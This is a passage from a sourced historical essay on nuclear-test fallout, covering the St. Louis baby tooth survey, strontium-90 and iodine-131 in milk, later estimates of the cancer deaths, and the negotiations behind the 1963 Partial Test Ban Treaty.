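Kennedy could have seen the threefold rise published in 1961 and perhaps the sevenfold rise published in 1963. Alvarez and Mangano write that the survey's results went to his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who discussed them with Kennedy. This is plausible, but Mangano is not a neutral source, since he directs the group that later acquired the survey's unused teeth. The Week's *Louise Reiss, 1920–2011* adds that Kennedy telephoned Reiss's home in 1961 and asked to speak to her. That story rests on the memory of her son, who answered the phone as a boy.

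*St. Louis Baby Tooth*, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's home page for a current study, goes further and claims that Kennedy cited the findings when he signed the treaty. In his July 1963 address to the nation, he spoke of children and grandchildren "with cancer in their bones, with leukemia in their blood". But this passage mentions neither teeth nor St. Louis, and strontium-90 had been a public issue since at least the 1956 presidential election. Even PeaceVoice, which credits the survey with influencing Kennedy, describes him as already seeking a treaty.

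### Eric Reiss's testimony

Congress heard from the committee. By the usual account, Eric Reiss, a physician and Louise Reiss's husband, told the Senate about the teeth, but the sources disagree about when. According to her New York Times obituary, reproduced in Pinky Show's *louise reiss rest in peace*, he presented the findings to a Senate committee in June 1963. Alvarez and Mangano write that he testified in August and cited the build-up of fallout in people as a reason to support the treaty.

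On 21 August Reiss testified before a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had members from both houses of Congress. *Local Fallout*, the version of his testimony that the citizens' committee printed in its journal, deals with iodine-131 in milk near the Nevada test site rather than the tooth results. Reiss noted in his written statement that the group had already submitted extensive testimony on worldwide fallout, so the tooth results may have reached Congress earlier.

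The August testimony relied on the AEC's own data. AEC monitors had measured radiation from fallout on the ground and compared it with the limit for radiation from outside the body. A reading of 0.087 roentgens an hour in a pasture twelve hours after an explosion was just within that limit. But a cow grazing there would pass iodine-131 into her milk, and the committee calculated that a small child who drank it could receive 175 to 1,200 rads (a unit of absorbed dose) to the thyroid.

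The committee applied this reasoning to 189 of the AEC's published readings, taken after 31 tests between 1952 and 1958. It made two estimates of the dose at each place, one based on measurements after the 1957 reactor accident at Windscale, England, and another, more than six times as high, based on experiments with cows. Children at 50 locations could have received 100 rads or more by the higher estimate, and the lower estimate exceeded 100 rads in 15 cases. Citing British scientists' estimate of the risk, the committee calculated that 100 rads would cause thyroid cancer in about one child in 286.

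These were possible doses for children who drank fresh local milk, since the committee had no measurements of the milk. The physicist Ernest Sternglass, who testified at the same hearings, describes what followed in *Secret Fallout, Low-Level Radiation from Hiroshima to TMI*. John Conway, the Joint Committee's executive director, asked Reiss why his group had offered only calculations. Reiss replied that it would have used measurements if there had been any, and asked "why were no measurements made or reported publicly" by those responsible for people's safety. He pointed out that a warning not to drink fresh local milk would have prevented most of the exposure.

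The Senate was holding its hearings on the treaty at the same time, and the Washington Post covered both that evening. The testimony could have helped the treaty by discrediting the AEC's assurances. But according to the same testimony, at least seven underground tests had leaked fallout, and the treaty allowed underground tests to continue.

Commoner believed that the survey's main influence came through the people who had taken part in it. In a 1997 interview quoted by Alvarez and Mangano, he recalled that parents had besieged the Senate with letters. In his view, the parents' fear did less to convince the senators than their knowledge, because "they knew how to spell 'strontium 90'" and could explain why it was dangerous. He had put this idea to Pauling 40 years earlier, so he had a motive to think it had worked. His account is at least consistent with the survey's reach, since tens of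 thousands of families had filled in a form about their own child's tooth. But we cannot tell from his recollection how many senators the letters moved, or how many of the writers had learned about strontium-90 from the survey.

### Following the donors

The survey measured children's exposure to strontium-90 but not whether it harmed them. Rosenthal wrote in his review, after the collection had ended, that the biological effects to expect from such levels, if any, were "unknown at present". He thought that continuous low doses might raise the mutation rate, but that without new methods the increase might take three or four generations to detect.

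Some committee members had hoped to learn more. Yvonne Logan, who began running the survey in the early 1960s, recalled wanting to track the children's health for 10 to 15 years. Nobody did, because the laboratory could not measure individual teeth accurately. The tooth collection stopped in 1970, when the grants ended.

In 2001 staff at Washington University found about 100,000 unused teeth in storage, still in envelopes attached to their cards. Neither the biology department nor Commoner wanted them, and Commoner suggested giving them to the Radiation and Public Health Project, Mangano's group, which campaigns against nuclear reactors. Strontium-90 decays slowly enough that the teeth still contained a measurable amount.

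In 2011 Mangano and his colleague Janette Sherman published a comparison of men born between 1958 and 1960 and bottle-fed in St. Louis. They measured 20 incisors from men who had died of cancer by age 50 and 40 incisors from men who had reached 50 without major health problems. The teeth of the men who had died contained, on average, more than twice as much strontium-90. The difference was statistically significant, but 20 teeth is a very small sample. Strontium in milk was also changing quickly in those years, so even small differences in birth date or place between the two groups could affect the result. According to Alvarez and Mangano, nobody has tried to replicate the study.

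The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has called the group's work seriously flawed, saying the group treats correlation as causation and confuses the risk from weapons fallout with radiation from power plants. The objection about power plants mainly concerns the group's other research, which measured strontium-90 in about 5,000 baby teeth from children living near six US nuclear plants. The objection about causation also applies to the St. Louis comparison. The commission regulates nuclear power plants, so it has a stake in the dispute too, but that does not affect whether its objection about causation is valid.

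A larger study is now under way at Harvard. Marc Weisskopf, a professor of public health there, obtained a five-year grant from the National Institutes of Health in 2019, at first to study early exposure to heavy metals in 1,000 of the teeth. The study's undated newsletter, *St. Louis Baby Tooth Study*, estimates that the stored teeth came from about 35,000 donors and reports that a little over 5,000 donors have joined. Participants answer questions about their health and take a test of memory and thinking. The researchers are also inviting 1,000 of them to give samples of blood, water and toenails. *Psychological Medicine* has accepted the first paper, and *Bombs and Baby Teeth* (Missouri Historical Society Press, 2026) has a chapter on early results.

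The Harvard team can link a tooth to a person's later life, which the original survey could not do. But fallout is only one of many influences on health that the team is studying. Its questionnaires also reach only living donors, so to learn whether strontium-90 caused fatal cancers, the researchers would also have to trace the donors who have died.

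## Milk and wheat surveys, and later estimates of the deaths

Baby teeth showed how much strontium-90 had been in the milk children drank years earlier. Finding out what people were drinking at the time required testing the milk itself, which the US Public Health Service had done monthly since 1957, in five areas at first and in ten from 1958. St. Louis had the highest levels of the original five cities and stayed near the top after the survey expanded. The *Strontium Program Quarterly Summary Report*, from the AEC's Health and Safety Laboratory, ranked it first of ten cities in November and December 1958, with roughly twice as much strontium-90 as New York.

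These samples covered little of the milk Americans drank. Each came from one group of farms on a single day, although most cities bought milk from many farms. The AEC ran its own tests, but outside New York it usually tested powdered milk, which differed from the fresh milk in shops.

### Milk from fifty cities

In the summer of 1958 Consumers Union, a non-profit that tests products for a magazine without advertising, bought milk over the counter in 48 American cities and two Canadian ones. Consumer Reports' *The milk all of us drink* (1959) describes the method. Shoppers in each city bought eight quarts a week for four weeks, generally from four large local dairies. Four ounces from each of the 32 quarts made up a one-gallon sample, and a commercial laboratory measured its strontium-90. The AEC supplied test samples to help check the laboratory's accuracy.

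The American cities in the Consumers Union survey averaged 8.0 pCi/g Ca. The Public Health Service's ten areas averaged 7.6 over about the same period, so the official national average was sound, but the figures for single cities were less reliable. Consumers Union found 12.6 in Chicago, where the Service had found 7.6, and 10.5 in New York, against the Service's 6.5. In St. Louis the official figure was higher, at 13.4 against 11.1.

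The survey also found that ten of the 13 American cities with the most strontium-90 were outside the Public Health Service's network. New Orleans had the highest level, at 15.6 pCi/g Ca, followed by Bismarck, North Dakota, and Boston. Los Angeles had only 1.9.

The health risk from these levels was harder to determine. Consumers Union took 30 rads over a lifetime as a rough permissible dose to an ordinary person's bones. It calculated that 1 pCi/g Ca in bone delivers about 0.2 rads in 70 years, so the limit in bone would be 30 ÷ 0.2 = 150 pCi/g Ca. The International Commission on Radiological Protection had set a limit of 100. But the calculation used several somewhat arbitrary safety factors, and Consumers Union conceded that the right limit might be anywhere from 30 to 1,500. It also noted that the limit for radiation workers had fallen from 100 rads a year in 1928 to 5 in 1957.

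The magazine advised readers to keep drinking milk. Its main demand was that the Public Health Service investigate fallout independently, saying the public should not have to rely on the agency that made the bombs. It argued that if a private organisation with limited means could test 50 cities, federal or state governments could afford a larger network.

Consumer Reports' *Strontium-90 in the Total Diet* describes a follow-up study in 25 cities that tested everything a hungry teenager might eat and drink. Milk supplied slightly more than half of the strontium-90, although the magazine had earlier put its share at about 80%.

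### Hot spots in the northern states and Wales

The AEC's own measurements already indicated a hot spot in the northern plains. Its milk samples from North Dakota contained 20 to 30 pCi/g Ca in the last three months of 1957, while the average in the Public Health Service's five cities was 4.35 pCi/g Ca for the whole year. Such places did not show up in a national average because few people lived in them.

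Higuchi describes how scientists and citizens in Minnesota and Wales, who resented their governments' control of information about fallout, began checking local food and drink for contamination during the pause in nuclear tests that started in late 1958. They found unusually contaminated wheat and milk. Officials then had to admit that their assurances of safety lacked a sufficient scientific basis, though not that anyone had been harmed.

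Some of the worst hot spots happened to overlap with areas of political dissent, which suggests that others may have gone unnoticed because nobody nearby was looking for them. A survey of city milk could easily miss hot spots. Consumers Union's milk samples from Duluth and Minneapolis contained 11.5 and 9.2 picocuries per gram of calcium, above the national average but well below the level in New Orleans. The wheat findings reached the White House, and *Nuisance to nemesis*, a thesis on fallout and military intelligence, calls contaminated wheat and milk the deciding factor for the White House.

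Local differences could affect whether people were within the limit. Consumers Union estimated that multiplying the average by five would cover most local variation. Average milk had up to 10 pCi/g Ca, so milk in the worst areas might have had about 50, more than half of the recommended maximum.

Averages also hid differences between people in the same place. The Nevada tests gave Americans an average thyroid dose of about 2 rads from iodine-131. But children received 6 to 14 rads on average, and those in the 24 most contaminated counties received 27 to 112, according to the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), a group critical of the nuclear weapons programme. Children received higher doses because they drank more milk and because the same amount of iodine gives a larger dose to a smaller thyroid.

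### Iodine-131 in Utah and the question of countermeasures

Little could be done about strontium-90 once it was in the soil, but less than 1% of the iodine-131 from a test was left after eight weeks. Farmers could feed their cows stored hay for a few weeks after a test, and dairies could turn contaminated milk into cheese or powder and keep it until the iodine had decayed.

In the summer of 1962, fallout from tests in Nevada raised the iodine-131 in Utah's milk, and the state health department persuaded dairies to divert contaminated milk and change the cows' feed. The Federal Radiation Council, which advised the president on exposure limits, said its guides were meant for the normal peacetime operations of the nuclear industry and did not apply to fallout. The guides therefore did not require anyone to act on iodine from a bomb test, even at levels that would have called for action near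 a reactor.

In a group of schoolchildren from south-western Utah, the average thyroid dose from the Nevada tests was about 12 rads and the highest was 140, but children who drank no milk received only about 1 rad, according to a 2006 review in American Scientist by three scientists at the National Cancer Institute. For the children who lived nearest the tests, these figures weaken the argument that doses were too low to justify countermeasures. Opponents could also argue that frightening parents away from milk would do more harm than the iodine, but this was a weaker argument against diverting milk, since the children could have drunk milk from elsewhere. Higuchi writes that the refusal of American and British officials to take countermeasures deepened public distrust.

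The AEC had known about the danger for years. Alvarez and Mangano report that its director of biology and medicine "cautioned against the use of milk in heavily contaminated areas" at the closed meeting in November 1954. The AEC could also warn people when it chose to, and it gave film manufacturers, but not dairies, secret forecasts of where fallout would land. Makhijani's *Radioactive Milk in America* describes how the AEC provided these forecasts after Kodak threatened to sue over fogged film.

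### The National Cancer Institute's estimate of thyroid cancers

The institute used fallout measurements from the 1950s to estimate how much radiation people had received. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Summary of the National Cancer Institute Report*, researchers estimated how much iodine-131 from each of 90 tests had landed in every county of the mainland United States. They then calculated how much had passed into the grass, the cows and the milk, where the milk was sold, and how much of it people of different ages drank. They estimated an average thyroid dose of 20 milligrays (2 rads), with the true figure probably between 10 and 40 milligrays.

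The county figures are more precise than the data behind them. A review by the National Academies pointed out that, away from the test site, monitors had directly measured the fallout from any given test at only about 100 places. The reviewers thought the national total was about right but the county doses were too uncertain to show how much any one person had received.

To turn doses into cancers, Charles Land of the institute used seven studies of people exposed to X-rays or gamma rays, including survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In these studies, a dose of 1 gray (100 rads) before the age of five raised the risk of thyroid cancer by 9 times the normal risk. The relationship was linear, so a tenth of that dose would raise it by 0.9 times. A girl's normal lifetime risk was 0.64%, and a dose of 100 milligrays in early childhood would therefore increase it to

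0.64% × (1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.2%

Land assumed that exposure after the age of 20 added no risk. For people exposed at younger ages, he estimated 49,000 extra thyroid cancers over their lifetimes, with a range of 11,300 to 212,000. About 400,000 people in the same population would have developed thyroid cancer anyway.

The range does not cover every uncertainty. Radiation from iodine inside the thyroid might be less harmful than the same dose of X-rays, and Land assumed for the central estimate that it was two thirds as harmful. If it were only a tenth as harmful, the estimate would fall to 7,500. Studies of children exposed to fallout from the Chernobyl accident have since supported a value of two thirds or more. Scientists also disagree about whether very small doses cause any cancer.

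Direct searches for the extra cancers have not settled the matter. *Thyroid Cancer Rates and 131I Doses from Nevada Atmospheric Nuclear Bomb Tests* (Gilbert, Huang and colleagues, 2010) compared cancer rates with the estimated doses and found further support for an increased risk, but could not quantify it. The rates did not rise with dose among people exposed between the ages of 1 and 15, even though they should have been among the most sensitive. Any such comparison is less reliable because some people moved after the tests.

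### The federal estimate of cancer deaths

Thyroid cancer is rarely fatal. IEER assumes that about 5% of the patients died, which gives roughly 2,500 deaths. CDC's *Potential Health Consequences from Exposure of the United States Population* estimates deaths from other cancers, based mainly on exposure to gamma rays from fallout on the ground, which reach every organ. The estimate covers fallout from the Nevada tests and from tests elsewhere in the world.

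The calculation is short. Adding together everyone's dose from 1951 to 2000 gives 217,000 person-sieverts, a unit that multiplies the average dose by the number of people. The International Commission on Radiological Protection put the risk of a fatal cancer at 5% per sievert. Multiplying the two gives

217,000 × 0.05 ≈ 11,000 deaths

Uncertainty about the risk alone widens this to between 2,600 and 19,100 deaths. If the doses could also be wrong by a factor of three either way, the range becomes 1,700 to 32,500. Strontium-90 and other substances inside the body might add about 650 deaths from leukaemia. Adding these and the thyroid deaths brings the total to about 14,000, close to the 15,000 that Alvarez and Mangano attribute to the CDC.

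Nobody could find these deaths in the statistics, because about 40 million Americans would die of cancer over the same decades without any fallout. By the same method, natural radiation received in the two decades when most of the fallout arrived would cause about 180,000 cancer deaths, 16 times as many as the fallout. CDC's *Feasibility Study of Weapons Test Fallout* calls the results "crude estimates".

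### Meyers's estimates from county death rates

In *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy*, the economist Keith Meyers (2021) looked for the effect of fallout directly in the death rates of 2,949 counties, without assuming how dangerous a given dose is. Wind and rain brought heavy fallout to some counties in 1951 and to others only in 1953 or 1957. Meyers could therefore compare the change in death rates after a county's first heavy fallout with the change over the same years in counties that had not yet received heavy fallout.

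Death rates rose by 0.293 per 1,000 people a year after heavy fallout, or about 3%. Deaths from cancer rose by 0.037 per 1,000. Deaths from car accidents, which fallout should not affect, did not change significantly. Meyers used the year-by-year version of this comparison to calculate about 359,600 extra deaths over roughly ten years, including 80,900 from cancer. Another model, using the average fallout over several years, gave between 87,700 and 279,900 deaths.

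| Estimate | Fallout covered | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cancer Institute | Iodine-131 from Nevada | Thyroid cancers, mostly not fatal | 49,000 (11,300–212,000) |
| CDC | Nevada and worldwide, radiation from outside the body | Cancer deaths | 11,000 (1,700–32,500) |
| Meyers | Nevada | Cancer deaths, about ten years | 21,100–80,900 |
| Meyers | Nevada | Deaths from all causes, about ten years | 87,700–359,600 |

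The estimates differ partly because they count different deaths. Most of the deaths Meyers estimates are not from cancer, and the federal scientists did not estimate non-cancer deaths because they thought the evidence at such low doses was too uncertain. But even Meyers's lowest figure for cancer deaths is nearly twice the CDC's, although it covers only Nevada fallout and about ten years instead of a lifetime.

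The timing of the deaths is one reason to doubt Meyers's estimate. According to the CDC, most cancers caused by radiation begin to appear 5 to 10 years after exposure and then become more common for the rest of a person's life. In Meyers's data, the increase in deaths peaks after 4 or 5 years and then declines. Leukaemia can appear that quickly, but it causes only a small share of cancer deaths. Meyers also suggests that radiation may kill by weakening the immune system, but uses deaths from influenza and pneumonia as a check because fallout should not affect them. If fallout had weakened immunity enough to kill hundreds of thousands of people, deaths from those diseases should also have risen, and they did not.

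Part of the pattern may therefore have a cause other than fallout, such as differences in how the populations of rural and urban counties were ageing. Meyers adjusted for age in one version and got similar results, but deaths by age were not available for each county until 1959. The estimates have also come down since a 2017 version of the paper, from which Alvarez and Mangano quote 395,000 to 695,000 deaths. However, *Long-Run Effect of Radiation Exposure on Mortality* (2024), which uses individual death records, also finds that fallout from Nevada shortened lives. The federal estimate is better supported as a figure for cancer, but it cannot rule out deaths from causes it does not include.

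Meyers also estimates that the test ban treaty may have saved 3 to 9.7 million American lives, but this estimate is much weaker. It assumes that without the treaty, the United States would have carried out all its later underground Nevada tests in the open air. Together, those tests had about 34 times the force of the earlier ones. Meyers acknowledges that moving underground probably led to larger tests and that the public would probably not have tolerated open-air testing for so long.

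### Results published 34 years after the treaty

Congress asked for the thyroid study in January 1983. It was essentially complete as early as 1990, according to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee (1998), but the National Cancer Institute did not publish it until October 1997. The minority members of the committee's investigations panel blamed mismanagement at the institute and a lack of guidance from the health department above it. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *National Cancer Institute's Management of Radiation Studies*, they found that researchers had delayed the report even though the data showed much higher doses to many children than anyone had believed. Alvarez and Mangano say the institute withheld key findings for nearly five years. By 1997, the youngest children of the early 1950s were in their forties, and some may already have had thyroid cancers that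 an earlier warning would have helped doctors find.

The governments that signed the treaty in 1963 had none of these estimates. The forecasts they had were even less certain and often concerned inherited defects rather than cancer. In 1958 a United Nations scientific committee estimated that a single dose of 1 rad to everyone in the world would eventually cause between 100 and 4,000 defective births per million people. Consumers Union calculated that this meant 125,000 to 5 million births, spread over many generations. At the time, scientists broadly agreed that any dose could cause genetic damage but disagreed about whether small doses caused cancer. Decades of research on the children of people exposed to radiation, including survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, have since found no inherited effects, and cancer has proved to be the main long-term harm.

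## The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and what fallout data contributed to it

Scientists' disagreement about the cancer risk from fallout became public in June 1956 and changed the argument for a test ban. After Bravo, some scientists had proposed a United Nations study of fallout that might lead to international regulation of tests. The United States and Britain wanted to keep the study separate from regulation. According to Higuchi, they sponsored a UN committee limited to technical questions and asked eminent scientists at home for their own reports. The US National Academy of Sciences and the British Medical Research Council reached similar, fairly reassuring conclusions about genetic damage, but they strongly disagreed about the cancer risk from strontium-90. Campaigners on both sides of the Atlantic could now demand a halt to testing as a precaution, without first proving that the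 tests caused cancer.

Opponents of a ban promised a technical solution, a "clean" hydrogen bomb that would produce little fallout. Early tests of such bombs produced much more fallout than the Hiroshima bomb.

The UN committee worked from 1956 to 1958. The United States and Britain had the most research and used it to push for a reassuring report, but Japanese and Soviet members resisted. Japan had found highly contaminated rice. The Soviet geneticists also had a domestic motive, because evidence of genetic damage helped them against Lysenkoism, the doctrine that had suppressed genetics in their country. In Higuchi's account, the committee's work changed how governments understood fallout and contributed to the pause in testing that began in 1958.

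Linus Pauling's 1957 petition added scientists' names to the case for a ban, but no new measurements. Pauling also forecast that the tests up to 1958 would eventually cause about a million seriously defective births and two million deaths of embryos and newborns, according to History News Network's *Children's Teeth, Collected Decades Ago, Can Show the Damage of Nuclear Testing*. Later research on inherited effects has not supported this forecast. On the other side, the physicist Edward Teller, a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, wrote in *Life* magazine that radiation from tests "may conceivably be helpful".

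### The moratorium of 1958 and its collapse

President Eisenhower had been interested in a halt to nuclear testing since 1954, largely because of how the United States looked abroad. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council that May (National Security Archive, 2003). The AEC and the Pentagon opposed a halt, and for four years Eisenhower did not overrule them.

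At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests. In the same week a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe advised Eisenhower that by the end of the year the United States could expect to be ahead in nearly all weight classes of nuclear weapon, so a ban would preserve that lead. In April the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better weapons were worth having "at the cost of the moral isolation of the United States".

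That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could detect secret tests. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Lewis Strauss, who had just left the AEC, objected, and Eisenhower answered that the AEC's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". All three countries hurried through more tests before negotiations opened on 31 October.

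The moratorium lasted almost three years. Khrushchev ended it on 1 September 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin. Kennedy resumed underground tests on 15 September and open-air tests on 25 April 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, including a 50-megaton Soviet bomb.

The public had known about strontium-90 in milk for years, but the Soviet Union and the United States still resumed open-air testing. Concern about fallout did affect how the United States tested. Kennedy started with underground tests and waited seven months before allowing open-air ones, and the AEC planned to reduce fallout by limiting the energy its bombs got from fission. Kennedy also worried that a test in Nevada would produce a mushroom cloud that people could photograph. Two days after the Soviet Union resumed testing, he and the British prime minister, Harold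 Macmillan, offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests without inspections, but Khrushchev refused.

### Three inspections or seven

The negotiators had spent most of the moratorium arguing about underground tests. A small underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, and seismologists could not always tell the two apart with the instruments of the time. The United States and Britain therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors.

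An error in secret data then made the problem seem worse. After a series of American underground tests in late 1958, the US Air Force unit that tracked foreign explosions concluded that explosions were harder to recognize than the Geneva experts had thought, and that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes. Soviet scientists correctly disputed the earthquake figures, which were much too high, but the unit's work was so secret that several years passed before a review found the mistake. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser used the figures when he told him that reliable control would require inspecting about 1,715 tremors a year. Eisenhower concluded that underground tests seemed impossible to control, and over the following months he began to favour a limited agreement.

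Another difficulty was that, according to calculations by Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. In theory this could reduce the signal by a factor of 200, so a 100-kiloton bomb would register as half a kiloton. But hiding even 10 kilotons would take a cavity of about a million cubic metres, and some of Eisenhower's advisers doubted that anyone could dig one.

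In 1960 the United States asked for about 20 inspections a year, one for every five tremors it expected to be unable to identify. The Soviet Union offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and offered two or three again at the end of 1962. By January 1963 the United States had lowered its request to between eight and ten, and Kennedy privately authorized his negotiator to settle for five. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on verifying limits on AI, gives the American figure in early 1963 as seven.

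Some arithmetic helps to show what was at stake. Suppose that 100 tremors a year looked suspicious, that inspectors chose among them at random, and that an inspection always exposed a test. The chance of catching a country that carried out five secret tests in a year would be roughly

1 − (1 − number of inspections ÷ 100)⁵

or 14% with three inspections, 30% with seven and 67% with 20. Intelligence about where to look would raise these chances, and inspections that found nothing at a real test site would lower them. No calculation could say which chance was high enough. Daley makes the same point about the actual dispute: both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

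Khrushchev also believed that inspectors would be spies. He had some reason to, since Eisenhower valued inspection as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In March 1963 he told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection to his offer.

A ban limited to the open air avoided the dispute because each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. American acoustic sensors picked up the Soviet explosion of 1 September 1961 almost at once, and analysts put it at about 150 kilotons. Wind also carried fallout across borders, where aircraft and ground stations could collect it. The material that people feared in milk could therefore also prove that a country had broken the treaty. *Nuisance to nemesis* ranks fallout sampling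 among the most important sources of American strategic intelligence in the early Cold War.

### Moving the tests underground

Underground testing could reduce fallout while allowing weapons development to continue. Higuchi writes that American opponents of arms control developed the technique for this purpose during the moratorium, and that Soviet scientists, torn between national security and the hazards of fallout, later developed it too. According to *Nuisance to nemesis*, the US Air Force also saw underground tests as a way to keep people from asking whether anyone could win a nuclear war, a question they might raise if fallout from tests alone could contaminate food.

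The idea of allowing such tests came up early in the talks. In September 1958 Teller was already seeking an exception for underground tests in any ban. In January 1959 John McCone, the AEC's new chairman, proposed banning only atmospheric tests until the two sides settled the problem of verification. Dulles thought this politically impossible because the Soviet Union could blame the United States for the failure of a complete ban. Eisenhower nevertheless offered a ban on atmospheric tests as a first step that April, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

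By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested underground, so a ban on open-air tests no longer meant giving up new weapons. Underground tests cost more, but a treaty that allowed them would restrict the weapons laboratories far less than a complete ban. In 1962 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, also pointed out to Kennedy that under such a treaty the United States could go on testing underground without worrying that the Soviet Union was cheating.

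### The Moscow talks and the Senate

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and made both more interested in an agreement, but their talks in January 1963 failed over the number of inspections. After exchanging secret letters with Khrushchev, Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University on 10 June and promised that the United States would conduct no more atmospheric tests as long as other countries refrained. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July he said that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

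Averell Harriman for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain met Khrushchev in Moscow on 15 July. They raised a complete ban, but Khrushchev took back all his concessions on inspections, and the negotiators agreed in principle that day on a limited ban. They spent part of the next ten days on the terms of withdrawal, because the White House needed the right to leave the treaty to win over the Senate. They initialled the text on 25 July.

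The American military was harder to persuade than the public. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that only testing in every environment could keep the United States ahead. On 9 July Kennedy worried aloud that the Chiefs might meet and formally oppose even an atmospheric ban, and that their opposition might leak while Harriman was in Moscow (John F. Kennedy Presidential Library, *John F. Kennedy Library releases 1963 Presidential Recording on Nuclear Test Ban*, 2007).

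The Chiefs accepted the treaty in August on four conditions: an "aggressive" programme of underground tests, well-supported weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring of other countries. The readiness condition alone cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended it in 1993. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, with the Chiefs' support and after a large White House campaign.

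### What Americans told pollsters

*The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989) reviewed 42 national and 18 state polls on testing and concluded that concern about fallout played only a limited role. Most Americans opposed stopping U.S. tests unilaterally, but they solidly supported an agreement that also bound the Soviet Union. The table adds figures from *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) and *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963), a poll published a week before the Moscow talks.

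| Date | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1955 | Whether the US "should continue its hydrogen bomb tests, or should we stop them now" | 80% continue | Graham |
| February 1956 | The same | 83% continue | Graham |
| April 1957 | "Have you heard of radioactive fallout or dust from atomic bombs?" | 33% had heard nothing; 27% could state facts about it | Graham |
| February to September 1959 (four polls) | The "most important problem facing this country today" | 1% to 3% named nuclear tests or the danger from atomic explosions | Graham |
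| Late 1959 | Whether to continue the moratorium | 77% in favour | Boyer |
| July 1963 | A test-ban agreement with the Russians | 73% in favour, 17% against | Harris |
| July 1963 | Kennedy's decision to test after the Soviets resumed | 82% approved | Harris |
| August 1963 (Minnesota) | Whether the test ban "will or will not strengthen world peace" | 78% thought it would | Graham |

The Harris poll also asked for reasons. The 73% in favour included 47% who approved without conditions. Within that group, only 10% of the public gave cutting fallout as their reason, while 16% wanted to find a way to end the tests and 11% wanted to end the risk of atomic war. Some of those who wanted the tests to end may also have been thinking of fallout.

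These figures make it less likely that an alarmed American public forced the treaty on its government, but they don't show that people were indifferent. By the late 1950s most Americans considered fallout a "real danger", according to History News Network, and the 1959 polls in which so few people named tests as the main problem were taken when only France was preparing to test.

Graham goes further and blames the campaigners for the treaty's limits. He argues that by pressing for a moratorium, which few Americans wanted, they hid the strong public support for a treaty with the Soviet Union, and that Kennedy discovered this support only after he had decided on a limited treaty. But Kennedy had already been willing to accept five inspections. More support at home might have let him accept fewer, but it could not have made Khrushchev accept inspectors, and by July Khrushchev had withdrawn even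 his offer of two or three inspections.

### The motives in the documents

The declassified records suggest several reasons for wanting a ban, and one of the most prominent is the fear that more countries would get nuclear weapons. In March 1963 Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, which he called "the greatest possible danger and hazard". China worried him most. He told Harriman to find out in Moscow whether the Soviet Union might act jointly against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. The Soviet leaders feared a nuclear-armed West Germany and hoped to isolate China, which had condemned the talks.

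Concern about proliferation better explains why both governments wanted a test ban than why they signed one that allowed underground tests. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010) reports that in July 1962 McNamara advised Kennedy that an atmospheric ban would have a "more limited" effect on the spread of weapons than a complete ban. A country could still develop a bomb by testing underground. Kennedy's advisers knew this but thought the limited ban was worth trying.

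The American lead in weapons also does little to explain why the treaty singled out the atmosphere. The lead made the treaty acceptable to American officials, but Bethe in 1958 and McNamara in 1962 had both argued that a complete ban would preserve that lead. The limited treaty let both sides continue developing weapons, and the Joint Chiefs thought the Soviet Union was ahead in testing very large ones.

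Concern for the country's image better explains the treaty. National Security Archive's *Current "Mini-Nukes" Debate Echoes Test Ban Failure 40 Years Ago* (2003) concludes from the documents that world opinion played a "central part" in White House support for a ban under both presidents. Time's *The Atom* reported that opponents of resuming atmospheric tests were less afraid of fallout than of "an international political disaster". The two concerns overlapped, because fallout was one of the main reasons people in other countries objected to the tests. An American official could think the health risk negligible and still want to stop the tests because Japanese or Indian voters thought it was serious.

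This is close to Higuchi's explanation. He argues that fallout became unacceptable through a long struggle over uncertain evidence among rival governments, appointed experts and protesters, and that some leaders came to see it as morally wrong. The records support the first part more clearly than the second. They contain many remarks about opinion abroad and few about children's health, although documents about negotiations are an unlikely place to find a president's moral views.

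Barry Commoner, Alvarez and Mangano give more credit to informed citizens, citing the tooth results that reached Kennedy's science adviser and the letters parents sent to senators. The National Security Archive's summaries of its 65 documents do not mention the teeth. The letters may have mattered in the Senate, but by the time it voted, Kennedy had already agreed to the treaty and the Joint Chiefs had dropped their opposition. The Archive does credit years of campaigning and the White House's efforts for the treaty's wide public approval.

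Kennedy's public case for the treaty combined these motives. His *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kennedy, 1963), delivered on 26 July, began with the power of nuclear weapons to destroy humanity "several times over". JFK Library's *Televised Address on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) lists four benefits he claimed for the treaty: greater national security, less risk and fear of fallout, lower tension, and fewer countries with nuclear weapons. In the released passage of the private meeting on 9 July, he named only one danger, proliferation. He may have stressed fallout in public partly because ten years of publicity had helped voters understand it.

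### Cleaner milk and hidden leaks

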